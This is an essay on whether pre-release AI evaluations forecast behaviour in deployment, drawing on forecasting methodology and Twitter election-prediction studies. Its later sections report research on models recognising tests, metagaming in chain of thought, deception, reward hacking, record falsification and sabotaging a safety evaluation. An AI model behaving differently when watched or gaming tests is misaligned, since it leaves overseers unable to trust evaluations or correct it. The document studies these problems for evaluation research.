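# Do Pre-Release AI Evaluations Predict Behaviour in Use? Advance Forecasts, Hindsight and Naive Baselines

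## What it takes to show that a test predicted something

A pre-release evaluation is a test that an AI developer runs on a new model before the public can use it. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) distinguishes tests of capabilities, such as whether a model can give useful instructions for building a weapon, from tests of tendencies, such as whether it shows gender bias when it rates job applications. In both kinds, the testers write or select the prompts, decide which tools the model may use and set the standard for a bad answer. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a release, and cite them as evidence that the model is safe enough to release. This reasoning holds only if behaviour in the test indicates behaviour in use, when the model will meet requests that no tester thought of.

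Developers can check that assumption by also measuring behaviour after release. They draw a random sample of real conversations, and a grader, usually another language model with written instructions, marks each reply that shows a particular fault. The share of marked replies is the production rate of that fault. Most production rates are small. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in November 2025. Graders found disallowed hateful content in 38 of every 100,000 replies and disallowed sexual content in 53.

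### From a test score to a forecast

OpenAI had also run GPT-5.1 on its Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that it selected because earlier models had answered them badly. The model gave unsafe replies to 15.9% of the hate prompts and 6.6% of the sexual-content prompts. Both figures are more than a hundred times the production rate, and in production the sexual-content fault was the more common of the two. The test is meant to find weak points, so its scores can't be read as production rates.

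A score becomes a forecast when someone attaches an outcome, a population, a time window and a grader to it. In the work of Williams and colleagues, the outcome was the rate of each fault on a list. The population was ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, excluding business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, a later model, the window ran from the 7th to the 21st day after release. The grader was a fixed OpenAI model with fixed instructions, which judged only the last reply in each conversation. Changing any of these changes the "true" rate, even if the model stays the same. A claim like "this model is less likely to deceive users" specifies none of them, so no later observation could count against it.

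Chan proposes testing forecasters with what he calls prediction evaluations. A developer runs one set of tests, then predicts the results of a second set that it is not allowed to run, and a judge compares the predictions with the results. A developer that does little better than chance probably does not understand how its results carry over to new situations. Chan himself raises the objection that a developer that doubts its tests could run more of them instead of making predictions. The method also does not show whether a developer can forecast real use, because the second set still consists of tests. Forecasting real use requires knowing which situations users will create as well as how the model will respond to them.

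### Before, after, and after but blind

The date of a forecast matters because it limits what the forecasters could have known. In an *ex-ante forecast*, they fix their numbers before the model's release, when the outcome does not yet exist. In an *outcome-blinded forecast*, they fix them after release but before seeing the outcome data. In a *retrospective analysis*, they compute a "prediction" when the outcome is already available to them and check how close it would have come.

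The Center for Open Science, which supports a public registry of research plans, makes similar distinctions in its guidance. It separates plans that researchers file before the data exist from plans filed when the data exist but nobody has observed them, when other people have seen them, and when the researchers hold the data but have not analysed them. Readers have to take more on trust with each successive category. Blinding can also be incomplete, because a team that makes its forecast six weeks after a release has probably used the model, heard colleagues complain about it and read about its failures in the press, even if it has not opened the outcome file. Van den Akker and colleagues, in a tutorial on preregistering analyses of existing data, warn that prior knowledge of the data can bias both hypotheses and analyses. An outcome-blinded forecast also arrives too late to inform the decision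 to release. Williams and colleagues used a forecast of this type for GPT-5.4 in their main analysis.

Retrospective analysis leaves many more choices open. An analyst checking a year later whether a developer's tests predicted how often a chatbot would deceive people must decide whether flattery is a form of deception or a separate category. The analyst must also choose which weeks to measure, and that choice can decide the result. Williams and colleagues found that the median fault varied more within one model's time in service than from one model to the next. The analyst must also decide what threshold counts as a rise, how to word the grader's instructions (which the analyst may revise if the first labels look odd), which faults are common enough to include, and which score to use. If each of these six choices has only two reasonable options, there are 64 possible analyses. If the tests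 were worthless and each analysis had a one-in-twenty chance of looking good by luck, at least one of 64 independent analyses would look good 96% of the time. These analyses share data, so the actual chance would be lower, but still more than one in twenty.

Choosing among the options after seeing which one agrees with the outcome is post-hoc fitting. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes that researchers can unintentionally fit a hypothesis to results they already have, through hindsight bias or a preference for evidence that confirms what they believe. *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) surveyed attempts to predict elections from Twitter data and found no paper that had forecast a future result.

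The usual safeguard is preregistration, a public and dated record of the hypotheses, forecasts and scoring rules. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), it lets readers tell which parts of a study the researchers settled before they saw the data and which they added afterwards. Researchers can still change a preregistered plan, and the plan itself can still be poor. The Center for Open Science gives the example of a team that registers 100 tests, gets five significant results and discusses only those five, when chance alone would be expected to produce about that many.

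### Skill, and the rule that knows nothing

A forecast can be honest, early and accurate, and still show nothing about the test behind it. Suppose a developer tracks 100 faults and uses its tests to forecast which of them will each occur in more than one reply in 10,000. It names ten. After release, ten faults exceed that rate, but only five of them are ones it named. With five false alarms and five misses, the developer can truthfully call its forecast 90% accurate. But someone who had never seen the model could have forecast that none of the faults would exceed the rate, and would also have been right about 90 of the 100.

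That person's rule is a *naive baseline*, a forecast that needs no evaluation of the new model. *Skill* is the improvement over such a baseline under the same score:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. In the invented case, the skill is 1 − 10/10 = 0.

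*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how meteorologists learned this in 1884. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% were correct. G. K. Gilbert then pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had made 95 errors (72 false alarms and 23 missed tornadoes), while the constant forecast would have made 51, one for each tornado. His skill relative to the constant forecast was therefore 1 − 95/51, or −0.86.

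Yet Finley knew something about tornadoes. He forecast 28 of the 51 that struck, and the constant forecast would have caught none. Someone who issued the same number of tornado forecasts, 100, at random would make about 147 mistakes to Finley's 95, which gives him a skill of 1 − 95/147, or about 0.36. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a reference page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the same value. His skill is therefore positive against random forecasts but strongly negative against the constant forecast. Percentage correct also treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, though a family deciding whether to go down to the cellar would not. The developer in the invented case could make the same defence, since five of its ten warnings were sound, but it would have to use a score that gives extra weight to misses and name that score in advance.

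So the choice of baseline needs as much care as the choice of score. Chance is often too easy to beat. Gayo-Avello objects to it in election forecasting because incumbents tend to win, and any method should at least do better than predicting that they will. The equivalent for AI models is the *previous-rate baseline*, which predicts that each fault will be as common as it was in the preceding model. A developer that already monitors its products has the data to compute it. It can be hard to beat when successive models are similar. For his prediction evaluations, Chan suggests a human baseline, a control group who know little about the model beyond its size and the computing power used to train it.

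### Three scores, three verdicts

Researchers who compare forecast rates with production rates mostly use one of three scores.

*Directional accuracy* is the share of cases in which a forecast correctly predicts whether a rate will rise or fall. A developer that gets the direction right for 15 of 20 faults scores 75%, but if 15 of the 20 rates rose, predicting that every rate would rise also scores 75%. The previous-rate baseline cannot be scored this way because it forecasts no change. Analysts often leave out small changes, which may be noise. This is sensible when judging direction, but it is unfair to the baseline when comparing rates, because it removes the cases in which "no change" was nearly right.

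*Multiplicative error* is the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller. If the outcome is 40 cases per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 10 and a forecast of 160 both have an error of 4×. Ratios suit rare events, for which a difference of 30 cases per 100,000 may be trivial or fourfold, depending on how common the event is. A ratio doesn't work when one of the numbers is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count and one to each sample size before dividing. Treating overestimates and underestimates alike is also a choice. Chan observes that underestimating a danger may harm society more than overestimating it, but adds that a regulator who punished underestimates more heavily would push developers to exaggerate.

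*Binomial negative log-likelihood*, or NLL, measures how surprising the observed counts were if the forecast was correct. Let *p* be the forecast rate, *N* the number of sampled replies and *K* the number that the grader marked. Then

NLL = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. Say the grader marks 1 reply in a sample of 10. A forecast of 10% gives −[ln 0.1 + 9 ln 0.9] = 3.25. A forecast of 1% gives 4.70 and a forecast of 50% gives 6.93. NLL is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule: on average over repeated samples, forecasters get their best score by stating the true rate, so they gain nothing by shading it. Even a perfect forecast has an NLL above zero, however, so the ratio in the skill formula means little here. Williams and colleagues subtract the baseline's NLL from the forecast's and look at the sign of the difference.

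The same forecasts can rank differently depending on which of these scores is used. The example below has two invented faults, one common and one rare, with two competing forecasts. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies, which is also the size of the sample after release.

| Fault | Previous model | New model | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a source | 250 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
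| Claiming to be human | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Each forecast gets one direction right and one wrong, so they tie at 50% on directional accuracy. A does better on multiplicative error, with errors of 1.5× and 1× (mean 1.25×) against B's 1× and 3× (mean 2×). B does better on NLL, with a total of 2,067.7 against A's 2,087.6.

This is because NLL treats every reply as a piece of evidence. A's error about invented sources amounts to 100 replies, and B's error about claiming to be human amounts to four. In an average over many faults, the common ones will therefore tend to determine the result. Whether that is right depends on the faults. If the rare one were giving usable help with a weapon, a threefold error about it might matter far more than any error about invented sources. Williams and colleagues say that in practice they care about large multiplicative errors, and that they chose NLL for their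 formal tests because it matches how the counts arise and is better suited to statistical testing. Those are good reasons, but an analyst who had already seen the results could find an equally good reason for either score.

### Does the date matter in itself?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating it. A theory *accommodates* a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and *predicts* the fact if it fits without having been built to. In the nineteenth century William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar", and in 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts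 in *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). Keynes thought that a theory proposed before its evidence usually has some other ground in its favour, and that this ground explains the apparent advantage of prediction.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, which the encyclopedia also describes, shows why so many people side with Whewell. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another correctly predicts all 99 before the coin is tossed, and then also predicts heads for the 100th. Nearly everyone would trust the second person's 100th call more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. But in Marc Lange's version, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The second person still predicted them in advance, yet both people seem about equally credible on the 100th, because anyone can see the pattern.

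Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference in terms of *overfitting*. A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through every point on a graph, but it then fits the noise in the data and will predict the next point badly. In their example, Annie has all the data before she forms her theory, while Penny forms hers from the first part of the data and predicts the rest accurately. Penny's success is some evidence that she did not overfit if an observer knows nothing else about the two theories, but it may add nothing if the observer can inspect them both. One way to inspect them is with Hirotugu Akaike's measure, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable numbers in the theory. Hitchcock and Sober think that when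 such scores are available for both theories, knowing who predicted what is of no further use.

Williams and colleagues converted Challenging Prompts scores into production rates by fitting a separate line for each fault, with two adjustable numbers and data from three earlier models. A line like that will often run close to its three points even if the relationship is accidental, so a close fit is weak evidence of a real relationship, regardless of when the line was fitted.

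One reply is that timing matters only as a sign of how freely the theorist adjusted the theory. Most philosophers who still defend prediction now hold some version of this view, called weak predictivism. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that the time-order of theory and evidence matters in itself. In Deborah Mayo's example, someone computes a class's average exam score from the students' scores. The resulting claim about the average was built to fit the data, but it is still as well supported as it could be. In statistics, *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid inference does not require preregistration.

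It seems that a retrospective result can be good evidence if the method left little to adjust. For example, replaying old conversations with a new model and counting the bad replies gives a rate directly, without a fitted curve. Readers outside the company can check a dated forecast, but they usually cannot see how much the team adjusted a retrospective method, how many graders it tried or which faults it dropped.

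Forecasting first has a drawback, which Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*. A scientist who has already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to manipulate the data that will test it, whereas one who builds the hypothesis afterwards has no need to. This risk is unusually high for AI developers, because the company that publishes the forecast usually also holds the conversations and runs the grader. Freezing the grader's instructions together with the forecast, as Williams and colleagues did, removes one way to manipulate the outcome, but the company still controls the sample of conversations.

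## Election forecasts from social media

Officials count the votes and publish the result, so election forecasters cannot alter the outcome they are trying to predict. Even so, researchers in the early 2010s repeatedly reported that Twitter messages predicted elections, and others then failed to reproduce that success. Critics asked for forecasts published before the vote and for comparisons with a simple rule.

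### Six German parties and a seventh

*Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010) studied the German federal election of 27 September 2009. The team collected 104,003 tweets, posted between 13 August and 19 September, that named one of the six parties in parliament or one of those parties' prominent politicians. They treated each party's share of the party mentions as a forecast of its share of the vote. The forecasts ranked the six parties correctly and missed their vote shares by 1.65 percentage points on average. The largest miss was for the Greens, who had 8.0% of the mentions and 11.4% of the votes. The team compared the forecasts with the last polls from six research institutes and concluded that the predictive power of tweet counts "even comes close to traditional election polls".

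The result was surprising because about 4% of the users had written more than 40% of the messages. Tumasjan and colleagues conceded that their sample might not represent the electorate, but suggested that the large number of people on Twitter might make up for the dominance of a few heavy users. The last tweets in their sample were from eight days before the vote, so the method could have produced a real forecast. But they published the study in 2010, after the election, so it is a retrospective analysis.

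Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with tweets they had gathered themselves. They found 178,825 party mentions for the same dates, compared with 102,666 in the original study. They could not explain the gap because the original paper did not describe how its tweets were collected. The parties' shares of mentions were still similar in the two studies, and the average error was 1.51 points, slightly lower than in the original.

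They then added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which was small but had a large following online. It received 34.8% of the mentions, more than any other party, but won only 2.1% of the votes cast for the seven. The average error rose to more than 9 points.

This choice determined whether the tweet count beat a naive forecast that gave every party an equal share of the vote. With six parties, equal shares would have missed by 6.7 points on average, so the original tweet count had a skill of about 0.75. With a seventh party included, which won 2% of the vote, equal shares would have missed by 7.1 points and the tweet count missed by 9.4, so its skill fell to −0.32.

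Jungherr and colleagues anticipated the defence that leaving out the Pirates was reasonable because nobody expected them to enter parliament. They wrote that if Tumasjan and colleagues had a rule for excluding parties, they should have stated it so that others could apply it to the next election. And if the expectation came from opinion polls, as it probably did, the Twitter method relied on the polls it was supposed to complement. The first complaint is a little harsh, since Tumasjan and colleagues did describe their six parties as those represented in parliament, and a forecaster could have fixed that rule in advance. But they gave no reason for the rule, and they did not limit their conclusion that Twitter was a valid indicator of political opinion to those parties.

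The choice of dates also affected the error. Neither 13 August, a Thursday, nor 19 September, a Saturday, had any special significance in the campaign. Jungherr and colleagues recalculated the error for other periods, again leaving out the Pirates.

| Tweets counted, 2009 | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 19 September (original dates) | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 1.62 |
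| 27 August to 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 September to 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 September to 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 September to 19 September | 3.34 |
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |

Of the seven periods, the original one has the smallest error. Some of the pattern may be noise, because a shorter period contains fewer tweets. But adding the last eight days before the vote also made the forecast worse, although one would expect the latest tweets to be the most informative. Readers can't tell whether Tumasjan and colleagues tried several periods and kept the best, because the researchers did not publicly commit to any of their choices before the election.

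Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2011) that their conclusions were "well supported by both data and analyses". According to Gayo-Avello, they also argued that Twitter should complement polls rather than replace them, and that the prediction method had not been their main finding. He took this as a retreat and pointed to the words "predicting elections with Twitter" in the title of the original 2010 paper. He was not quite fair about complementing polls, because that paper had already suggested Twitter might do so.

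### The incumbent as a baseline

Gayo-Avello's April 2012 survey lists eight flaws in this kind of research. Two are about testing: the lack of any real forecast and the use of chance as a baseline. Two are about definitions, because researchers disagreed on what counts as a vote on Twitter (a tweet, a user or a favourable tweet) and on which result a forecast should match (polls, votes or seats). The remaining four are about the tweets. Software that sorted them into positive and negative was often barely better than random. Researchers took rumours and propaganda at face value, ignored differences in age, place and social group between Twitter users and the population, and overlooked that people who do not tweet about politics also vote.

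Gayo-Avello wants researchers to check how well they could have predicted past elections by assuming that incumbents win. If their own method is not substantially better, he writes, they have "a convoluted Rube Goldberg version of the baseline", meaning a needlessly complicated way to do what the simple rule does. Incumbents are usually better known than their challengers, and people tweet more about politicians they have heard of. A count of tweets could therefore pick winners reasonably well just by identifying who already holds the seat, which anyone can look up.

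The incumbency rule does not work when nobody is defending the seat. It also cannot forecast the vote shares of six German parties, for which the natural equivalent would be each party's share at the previous election. Forecasters can do better than this rule without Twitter. Washington Monthly agreed with Gayo-Avello about incumbency but said that he, like other computer scientists, seemed largely unaware of political scientists' existing work on election forecasting.

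Gayo-Avello also thought that failures were going unpublished, and he reported one of his own. He had collected tweets during the 2008 presidential campaign and applied simple methods like those in the published successes, state by state. They predicted that Barack Obama would win every state sampled, including Texas, which he lost. The data over-represented young people from urban areas, who strongly favoured Obama. Gayo-Avello compared the episode with the 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest*, which surveyed its own readers, telephone subscribers and car owners. The magazine forecast a landslide for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote.

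Attempts in other countries were also less successful than the German study. Gayo-Avello describes a study of the 2011 Dutch Senate election that found tweet counts were a poor predictor, and one of Singapore's 2011 general election with a much larger error than Tumasjan and colleagues had reported. In Ireland, Bermingham and Smeaton combined tweet counts with sentiment and did worse than traditional polls, even though they had trained their method on polls from the same election. Gayo-Avello's *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012), a longer review published that June, concluded that researchers had "rather exaggerated" Twitter's predictive power. It found no strong evidence that social media could replace polls, though they might give a glimpse of the outcome.

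### The methods applied to new elections

The most direct test of a method that worked once is to use it again unchanged. In *How (Not) To Predict Elections* (2011), Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello did this for six contested US Senate races from 2010. They had 234,697 tweets for the January special election in Massachusetts between the Democrat Martha Coakley and the Republican Scott Brown. For the other five races, held that November, they had 13,019 tweets from a random sample of tweets from the week before the vote.

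They tried two methods. The first was the tweet count from the German study, limited to tweets that named only one of the two candidates. The second used sentiment, adapting a technique that O'Connor and colleagues had applied to consumer confidence and presidential approval. A program labelled each tweet positive, negative or neutral by adding up its positive and negative words, and the forecast for candidate A against candidate B was

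A's share = (positive tweets about A + negative tweets about B) / (all positive and negative tweets about A or B)

Each method picked the right winner in three of the six races. The tweet count missed the candidates' vote shares by 17.1 points on average and the sentiment method by 7.6. Professional polls are usually off by 2 to 3 points, according to *Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2011), a shorter account of the same tests. The worst forecast was for Kentucky, where the tweet count gave the Republican Rand Paul 95.3% of the vote and he won 55.7%.

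Both methods also did worse than forecasting a tie in every race, which requires no data and would have missed by only 4.1 points on average because the races were close. The incumbent rule could be applied in three of the six races and picked the winner in all three, while the tweet count picked two of those winners and the sentiment method one. Six races are too few to establish how often either method fails, but they show that the German success did not carry over automatically.

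In Massachusetts, a forecast based on tweets from the six days before the vote would have named the wrong winner. Coakley had 53.86% of those tweets, but Brown won with 51.9% of the vote. The researchers were nearly misled because Brown had 53.25% of the tweets in their full dataset, which looked like an excellent prediction. That dataset included tweets from the ten hours after the election, when people were talking about his win.

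The sentiment method came within about a point of Brown's vote share using only tweets from before the election, but Metaxas and colleagues were suspicious of that result too. They labelled 2,259 Massachusetts tweets by hand, and the program's labels matched theirs 36.85% of the time, while random labels would have matched about a third of the time. They also ran the program on 925 tweets from an organised smear campaign against Coakley, and it labelled more of them positive (369) than negative (344).

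This may explain why the sentiment method had the smaller error. If the program had assigned positive and negative labels at random in equal numbers, the formula would have given every candidate about 50%, regardless of how many tweets each received, and 50% is a good guess in close races. Part of the method's advantage over counting tweets could therefore come from near-random labels pulling its estimates towards 50%.

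Earlier work by the same group shows why one success is weak evidence. Lui, Metaxas and Mustafaraj tested whether Google searches predicted congressional elections, grouping the races by how strongly the candidates contested them. In the best group, search volume identified 81% of the winners in 2008 but 34% in 2010, which is worse than tossing a coin. Incumbents won 91.6% of the races they entered in 2008 and 84.5% in 2010, a year of considerable public discontent.

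Metaxas and colleagues concluded that a forecasting method should be an algorithm with every setting fixed before the election, including the dates, the keywords, how to clean the data and how to interpret the results. They also asked for a testable explanation of why the method should work. This requirement goes further than preregistration, which would allow a method that nobody understands. Such an explanation would have been useful in Germany, where no theory explained why people should mention parties in proportion to their votes, or why the Pirates should be an exception.

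### When Twitter data added something

Some of the evidence is positive. In *The Party Is Over Here*, Livne, Simmons and colleagues studied almost 700 candidates for the House, the Senate and state governorships in 2010. They combined what the candidates themselves wrote on Twitter, and the material they linked to, with facts such as party and incumbency. Gayo-Avello reports that their model correctly classified 88% of candidates as winners or losers with the Twitter data, and 81% without it. Adding the Twitter data reduced errors from 19% to 12%, a skill of 0.37 relative to a baseline that already included incumbency.

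Gayo-Avello called this gain noticeable but not substantial. He also objected that a forecast of "win" or "lose" discards important information about tight races. Metaxas and colleagues pointed to another figure from the same work, 49 correct winners in 63 races, or 78%. That is below the 81%, though the two figures may not cover the same races. They also doubted that the gain would last, because candidates change how they use Twitter from one campaign to the next. However, Livne and colleagues published the number readers need to judge how much the Twitter data contributed. That number is positive, but a forecast of the next election was still missing.

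In August 2013, the sociologist Fabio Rojas of Indiana University made a much bolder claim in the *Washington Post*, writing that he and his colleagues had "predicted the winner in 404 out of 406 competitive races" for the House in 2010. Their measure was the Republican candidate's share of the tweets that mentioned either major candidate. Nagler replied in *No, You Can’t Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares* that the researchers' own graph contradicted the claim. It showed that many Republicans had lost with more than half of the tweets and many had won with less than half.

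Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, suspected that the 404 came from a larger statistical model in the paper, which also included whether a Republican held the seat, John McCain's 2008 performance in the district and the share of its residents who were white. He also suspected that the figure was *in-sample*, meaning that the researchers had scored the model on the same races they had used to fit it. If so, the count is weak evidence about both tweets and future elections. Nagler accepted that tweet share had some predictive power in that model beyond the other variables, which resembles what Livne and colleagues had found. He thought this was interesting, but far from showing that tweets predict elections.

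The word "competitive" made the claim sound more impressive than it was. Roll Call's *Twitter Can't Yet Predict Elections* pointed out that the Rothenberg Political Report, an election newsletter, had rated just over 100 House seats as less than safe that year. In 19 of the previous 23 elections, more than 90% of House members seeking re-election had won. A forecaster could therefore have predicted most of the 406 winners without Twitter data, and an informative test would have concentrated on the hundred or so seats in doubt.

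How far the criticism changed later practice is unclear. *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021) still recommends Gayo-Avello's meta-analysis as one of the best introductions to the subject, mentions only one other, and repeats his advice to use an election baseline. *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (2024) notes that methods based on the text of tweets have had limited accuracy and predictive capability, and instead analyzes polls that users run on Twitter. Neither paper is a systematic review, so they don't show whether advance forecasts and strong baselines have become usual.

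### Which flaws carry over to AI evaluations

Five of Gayo-Avello's eight flaws have close counterparts in AI evaluation. The clearest is hindsight. If a developer compares its tests with production rates after release, leaving out one badly forecast fault could improve its average as much as leaving out the Pirate Party did. Advance forecasts should be easier to arrange than in politics, because a developer chooses its own release dates and can record its numbers the day before. Weak baselines are also a shared problem, and the previous-rate baseline corresponds to predicting that the incumbent will win.

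Test prompts can be as unrepresentative of real use as Twitter users are of voters. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are unrepresentative on purpose. Developers are better placed to correct this than election researchers were, because they can draw a random sample of real conversations. Researchers counting tweets could not reliably find out which users were old enough to vote.

Graders in AI evaluations can misclassify text, as the crude sentiment classifier did in election forecasting. A language model can take account of context that a list of positive and negative words misses, but its task is harder because the faults are so rare. Suppose 50 replies in 100,000 contain a certain fault, and a grader finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag about 150 replies, two-thirds of them wrongly. If the developer uses the same grader for the forecast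 and the outcome, the two rates may agree closely because both include the same false alarms. Hand-labelling a sample, as Metaxas and colleagues did, would reveal the false alarms.

The true outcome is harder to establish for AI behaviour than for elections. Researchers could argue about whether to predict votes or seats, but officials published both. Nobody publishes an official count of deceptive replies, so the outcome a forecast is checked against depends on the grader's instructions.

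The other three flaws apply much less. Election researchers needed a rule for turning tweets into votes, while a developer observes a model's replies both in testing and in use. Some conversion is still necessary when the test prompts are unusually hard. Propagandists can flood Twitter with fake accounts, but they can't tamper with a private test set in this way. Twitter data also misses voters who never tweet, but a forecast of a chatbot's replies doesn't need to cover people who never use it. The nearest equivalent is users who do not let the company study their conversations, because a forecast checked only against other people's conversations may be wrong about theirs.

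## Replaying past conversations, tested in hindsight

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it warned that error rates on its Challenging Prompts, which it chose for their difficulty, "are not representative of average production traffic". It repeated the warning in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2.

Narrow coverage also makes tests misleading. For the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI measured deception, meaning replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. In real traffic from a trial before the general release, the rate was 1.6%, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The rate also fell, from 11.8% to 5.4%, in a test built from prompts that had previously led to deception. But it rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on impossible coding tasks, and from 34.3% to 88.8% when testers asked about images they had removed and demanded the answer in a strict format. A forecaster with only the coding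 and missing-image results would have expected GPT-5.2 to deceive users more often than GPT-5.1 did.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model classify each transcript as real traffic or an evaluation. The tests included suites that look for scheming (covertly pursuing the wrong goals) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring), the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The copy classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones, in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply to a real user's message.

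The detector seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file named solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), an independent benchmark, uses a similar procedure but averages over many questions to the judge, which guards against a result that depends on one wording. However, wording is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 5% and 99%.

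A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also had monitors read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. One monitor looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and another looked for metagaming. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

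| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Real chats | Simulated chats | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector answers "evaluation" | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% | 0% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% | 29.06% |

The 26.80% figure is less typical of the scheming tests than it looks, because about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming transcripts came from one test, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. The monitor found that 43.68% of those transcripts mentioned a test, but it found no such mentions in eight of the other fourteen scheming tests.

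Chain-of-thought figures also don't capture any awareness that the model does not write down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in a scenario that tempts it to falsify records. Between a late stage of its capabilities training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing the metagaming down. OpenAI gave a similar caution about a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

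The close match between 5.38% and 5.12% is limited evidence for two reasons. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas in a forecast a new model has to continue an older model's conversations, which may contain more clues that it is being tested. The comparison also didn't include the Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, notes that tests drawn from real traffic don't have the problem of evaluation awareness. The Challenging Prompts come from real users, so evaluation awareness probably explains little of the error in forecasts based on them. A likelier cause is that they were selected for difficulty.

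It is also unclear whether recognising a test makes a model behave better, which is the usual worry, or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in long agent tasks and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a good deal, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. A forecaster therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than the test results.

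### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation tests a model on an ordinary sample of recent user prompts, rather than on invented or specially selected ones. It has five steps, where Y is the model already in use and X is the candidate for release.

1. The developer draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message, which is called the prefix, and deletes everything after it.
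2. X writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. The developer adds any important new kinds to the list and freezes the grader's instructions for each fault. The grader then marks the replies.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the rates.

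The forecast for a fault *c* is simply the share of simulated replies that the grader marked:

forecast for c = (replies by X marked for c) / (prefixes sampled from Y)

For example, GPT-5.1 replied to prefixes from conversations with GPT-5, and the grader marked hateful content in 20.2 of every 100,000 replies. In real use, the rate was 38.0 per 100,000. The method doesn't fit a line that an analyst could adjust.

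The calculation assumes that people will ask X much the same things as they asked Y. A new feature, a news event or the start of the school year could change that, and a more capable model may attract requests that nobody made before. The calculation also assumes that the simulation gives X the same information it would get in use, which is hard to arrange when a reply depends on a web search or another tool whose results keep changing.

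Each simulation covers only one reply, and Y wrote the earlier replies in the prefix. If X would gradually encourage a lonely user to depend on it, the simulation could miss the build-up. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is somewhat reassuring about average rates, but less so about faults that develop over a long conversation.

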